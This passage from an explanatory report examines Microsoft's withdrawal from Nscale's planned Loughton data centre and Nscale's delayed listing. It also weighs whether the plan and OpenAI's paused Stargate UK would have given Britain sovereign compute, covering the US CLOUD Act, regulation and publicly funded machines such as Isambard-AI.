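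Even that money is now further off. On 10 November the Telegraph reported that executives were considering a delay, though Reuters could not verify this when it published *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026). In early December further reports said that Nscale had put off the listing until 2027, most likely March. *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, attributed the delay to investors' changing mood about AI infrastructure and to obstacles at construction sites in Britain and Norway. 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026) warned that Anthropic's contract could end if Nscale ran short of money or missed its deadlines.

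Loughton is in a poor position to compete for these funds. It would cost £2 billion (about $2.7 billion), nearly everything Nscale hoped to raise from the listing. Microsoft was the only customer the companies had publicly named for the site, so Nscale now has no contract there to show a lender. The Anthropic project has a customer and a deadline, and failure there would harm Nscale far more.

### The rest of the $30 billion

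Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton does not by itself reduce its $30 billion pledge. The company has not published a separate figure for Loughton, but Nscale's £2 billion equals about 9% of the pledge, or 18% of the half meant for capital expenditure. Even if Microsoft had intended to cover the whole cost by 2028, more than $27 billion of the pledge would remain.

The data centres nearing completion at Acton and Newport are separate from the Nscale project. They are the clearest sign that Microsoft is building in Britain, although they may be part of its 2023 pledge.

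In the October remarks that BNN Bloomberg quotes, Microsoft did not say whether it still planned to spend the full $30 billion or where it would spend the money once meant for Loughton. It doesn't appear to have published how much it has spent so far. Almost two of the pledge's four years have passed, so at an even pace Microsoft would have spent nearly $15 billion by now.

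## Whether the plan would have given Britain sovereign compute

Even if Loughton had opened on time, people would have disagreed about whether it gave Britain sovereign compute, or computing capacity that a country meaningfully controls. Politicians and companies use the term for at least four things: chips on national soil, domestic ownership, freedom from foreign legal orders, and guaranteed access for the state and researchers. Loughton would have put the chips in Britain under a British operator, but an American company would have decided who used them, and American courts could have ordered that company to hand over customers' data.

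### Location, ownership and access

Location is the easiest test of sovereignty to pass. When the BBC asked whether Britain risked losing control of its data, Satya Nadella replied, "We are making investments on UK soil," according to TechInformed. Location matters because British courts and regulators have power over a building in Essex and the equipment inside it. But Azure is a worldwide system, and Microsoft can change or withdraw its services in Britain from another country.

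Ownership is less clear. Nscale, a British company, would probably have owned the chips, since Microsoft was only leasing the capacity. But Nvidia designs those chips in California and has them made in Taiwan. The UK government pointed out that they include designs from Arm, which is headquartered in Cambridge, but the Japanese group SoftBank owns most of Arm.

*A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, asks how sovereign infrastructure can be if American companies fund, design, build and operate it. That description overstates American control of Loughton, which the British company Nscale was to build and operate. But once Nscale had leased the capacity to Microsoft, it could not have offered the same chips to a British university or ministry.

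The plan was weakest on guaranteed access, because neither company's announcement reserved any capacity for the state or for researchers. Nscale wrote that the site would provide Azure services "across the UK". The National Health Service could have bought computing time as an Azure customer, but it would have had only the rights in its contract.

The US government could also have interfered with access. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions. Microsoft said it had not stopped its services to the court itself. RUSI gives the example of Elon Musk, who boasted that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he cut off its Starlink satellite service.

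### American orders for British data

The main law in this debate is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which grew out of a dispute with Microsoft. In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for a customer's emails, and Microsoft refused to hand over those it stored in Dublin. Congress passed the Act while the case was before the Supreme Court. A cloud provider under US jurisdiction must now obey a valid order for data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored.

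Microsoft would have controlled Azure customers' data at Loughton, so the US CLOUD Act would have applied to it. A British provider such as Nscale might also have been subject to the Act, which can apply to foreign companies that do enough business in the United States. Nscale has a large site in Texas.

The Act has limits. To read the content of emails or files, investigators generally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause that the material contains evidence of a crime. The provider can ask a court to cancel or narrow an order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and obeying would risk breaking the law of a country that has a data agreement with the United States. Britain has had such an agreement since October 2022. American authorities may not use it to target people in Britain, but they keep their other legal powers.

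On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's director of public and legal affairs in France, told a French Senate inquiry into public procurement that he could not guarantee the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without France's consent. Testifying under oath, he said that this had never happened, and that Microsoft resists requests it considers unfounded but must comply with valid ones. The same US law covers the data Microsoft holds in Britain.

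Microsoft promises to challenge government requests for business and public-sector customers' data where it has legal grounds. In April 2025 it also promised European governments that it would go to court against any order to suspend their cloud services.

Customers can also encrypt their data and keep the keys, so that Microsoft has only encrypted files to hand over. This protects stored data, but an AI model normally has to process readable text, so the machine must decrypt the data first. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs have a "confidential computing" mode that hides data from the machine's operator during processing. Customers who use it are less exposed, but they have to trust the design of an American chip.

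### What Britain stood to gain and lose

Ministers made an economic case for the package. The UK government said British businesses would get the advanced chips they needed "to adopt AI, innovate and compete", and Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, promised tens of thousands of skilled jobs. RUSI called the investment a success in one respect, because it would let Britain stay relevant in AI without Chinese money.

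Loughton itself would have added few permanent jobs. Nscale's £2 billion investment was to create up to 250, which works out to at least £8 million per job. A stronger argument for the plan is that the contract would help a British firm grow into a large international supplier. Nscale has grown quickly since September 2025, but mostly through data centres abroad.

A British site would also have put the chips closer to users in Britain. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a request from London to Narvik and back takes at least 20 milliseconds, and one to Texas about 80. This delay matters for live speech or for software that makes many short requests in a row, but much less for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer.

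Some customers must keep their data in Britain. Microsoft already had data centres there that they could use, and Loughton would have added AI capacity. But using a British data centre does not guarantee that all data stay in the country. In documents that the Scottish Police Authority released in 2024, Microsoft said it could not guarantee that all policing data on its cloud would stay in Britain.

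The main argument against the plan is that Britain would supply land and electricity while American companies kept the most valuable part of the business. Mike Bracken, founder of the Government Digital Service, warned that Britain could end up "laying the foundations of other countries' successful technologies", according to TechInformed. RUSI traces the problem to a shortage of British capital for growing companies, which is why Google could buy the AI laboratory DeepMind for £400 million in 2014. The concern has outlasted the Loughton plan, and *Nvidia's $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* (Koopman, 2026) reports a warning that even Nvidia's $250 million investment in British AI safety research in October 2026 could deepen reliance on American technology.

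### Whether the investment weakened regulation

RUSI also feared that ministers would go easier on American companies over tax, online safety and AI rules once they depended on those companies' money. A partial test came on 16 October 2026, thirteen months after Microsoft's pledge, when the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed giving the company "strategic market status" in business software.

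Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, explains that the status is for companies with "substantial and entrenched market power" and does not imply wrongdoing. It would let the CMA impose specific rules, for example on how Microsoft bundles Word, Excel, Teams and its Copilot assistant. The regulator linked the case to sovereignty, arguing that it was increasingly important for "resilience and strategic autonomy" that customers could switch providers. Microsoft disagreed with the proposal and said its products already worked alongside competing services.

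The $30 billion pledge did not stop a British regulator, the CMA, from acting against Microsoft, but the CMA makes these decisions independently of ministers. According to its *Proposed decision* (2026), it has until 13 February 2027 to decide, and designation would not by itself change how Microsoft sells anything. The proposal covers business software rather than data centres, although EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) lists cloud licensing among the subjects the regulator may take up next.

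News of Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton broke two days after the CMA's announcement. The timing is probably a coincidence, given the grid delay.

Tax is a better test of ministers' own resolve. Kirkwood cites a Politico report that the government would replace the digital services tax with "a global solution" once one existed. Campaigners fear that ministers will trade the tax away before then. The visible pressure on ministers is President Trump's threat of tariffs, which Britain would face with or without a data centre at Loughton. There is little evidence so far that the companies' pledges have changed British rules.

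### Stargate UK

In the September 2025 package, the companies advertised Stargate UK, rather than Loughton, for "sovereign workloads". OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) lists critical public services, finance, research and national security among the intended uses. OpenAI had signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government two months earlier.

The companies behind Stargate UK expected to use several sites but named only one, Cobalt Park in North Tyneside, near Newcastle. The government had just included Cobalt Park in an AI Growth Zone, an area where it promises data centre developers faster planning and better access to power. Blackstone's planned £10 billion data centre campus in Northumberland is in the same zone but was not part of Stargate UK. Some accounts wrongly place Stargate UK at Loughton.

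Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment* describes "sovereign compute" in this project as the processing of sensitive data within national borders. OpenAI went further and promised local computing for cases "where jurisdiction matters". But OpenAI is an American company, so unless it arranged for someone else to control the customers' data, the CLOUD Act would have applied to Stargate UK much as it would have to Azure at Loughton.

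OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026, just after the quarter in which it was supposed to consider taking the first 8,000 GPUs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. The regulatory complaint was mainly about copyright, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). Britain has been arguing over whether developers may train AI on copyrighted work without permission.

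Neither reason fully explains the pause. Copyright rules matter most for training new models, whereas OpenAI planned to use Stargate UK to run existing ones. Energy costs are a more convincing reason, and a rough estimate gives an idea of their size:

- At Loughton's ratio of power to chips, the full 31,000 GPUs would draw about 67 MW, or 590,000 megawatt-hours a year.
- If British electricity cost £100 more per megawatt-hour than electricity at a rival site abroad, the extra bill would be about £59 million a year.
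- At Loughton's cost per GPU, building the capacity would cost about £2.7 billion, so the extra electricity would add roughly 2% of that each year.

A difference that large could determine where a company builds, but OpenAI also dropped its plan to rent capacity directly at Narvik, where hydroelectric power is cheap. Bloomberg linked the British pause to OpenAI's efforts to cut its spending plans before going public. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* also suggested that wider uncertainties might be behind the decision.

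OpenAI said the project was paused rather than cancelled, but gave no date for a restart. By late October, however, Kirkwood had cited coverage of OpenAI's decision in writing that companies had abandoned investment pledges linked to the Tech Prosperity Deal.

### The 4,600 GPUs that remain

Without Stargate UK and Microsoft's machine at Loughton, only 4,600 (8%) of the 58,640 GPUs in Nscale's British plan remain. Nscale could still install chips at Loughton if it found another customer.

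The 4,600 GPUs were for Nvidia's DGX Cloud, including a marketplace where developers can rent GPUs from several providers. Nscale's announcement gave no location or delivery date, and the company does not appear to have reported installing any of them since. In September 2025 Nvidia wrote that 60,000 of its GPUs were "now being established in the U.K." through Nscale, although OpenAI had not ordered its share.

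Even 4,600 GB300s would be a large machine by British standards. They would need about 10 MW and would be roughly twice as fast as Isambard-AI at 8-bit AI calculations.

### Publicly controlled computing

Isambard-AI meets more of the tests for sovereign compute than Loughton would have. It belongs to the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded machines that also includes the Dawn supercomputer at Cambridge. Academics, public bodies and small companies can apply to use these machines free of charge, and public bodies decide which projects get time. A British university runs Isambard-AI, so American investigators would normally have to go through the British authorities to obtain data from it. But its GPUs also come from Nvidia, so Britain would still depend on American suppliers and US export policy to replace or expand it.

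The public machines are small compared with the commercial plans. In January 2026 the government announced £36 million to make the Cambridge facility six times as powerful by that spring. Nscale's budget for Loughton was more than fifty times as large. The government also has a Sovereign AI Unit, with up to £500 million to support British AI companies and give them access to computing power and data. This funding is about 2% of Microsoft's pledge, but the unit can choose projects for their value to Britain, while Microsoft has no duty to do so.

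Ministers do not appear to have changed their computing policy in response to Microsoft's withdrawal. Before Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister in 2026, he signalled that he would enforce regulation more strongly and drop Starmer's "tech boosterism". Kirkwood found the approach more "scattered" in practice.

The largest public commitment Burnham inherited was the government's July 2025 promise to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, to 420 exaFLOPS. That figure appears to use the same "sparse" measure that gives Isambard-AI 21 exaFLOPS and would give Loughton about 230. If so, the public machines would together be nearly twice as fast as the supercomputer Microsoft and Nscale planned. Meeting the target with GB300s would take about 42,000 GPUs and 90 MW, as much power as Nscale wanted for the whole Loughton site. Newer chips should need less power, but the government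 will still have to find sites with a grid connection before 2030.
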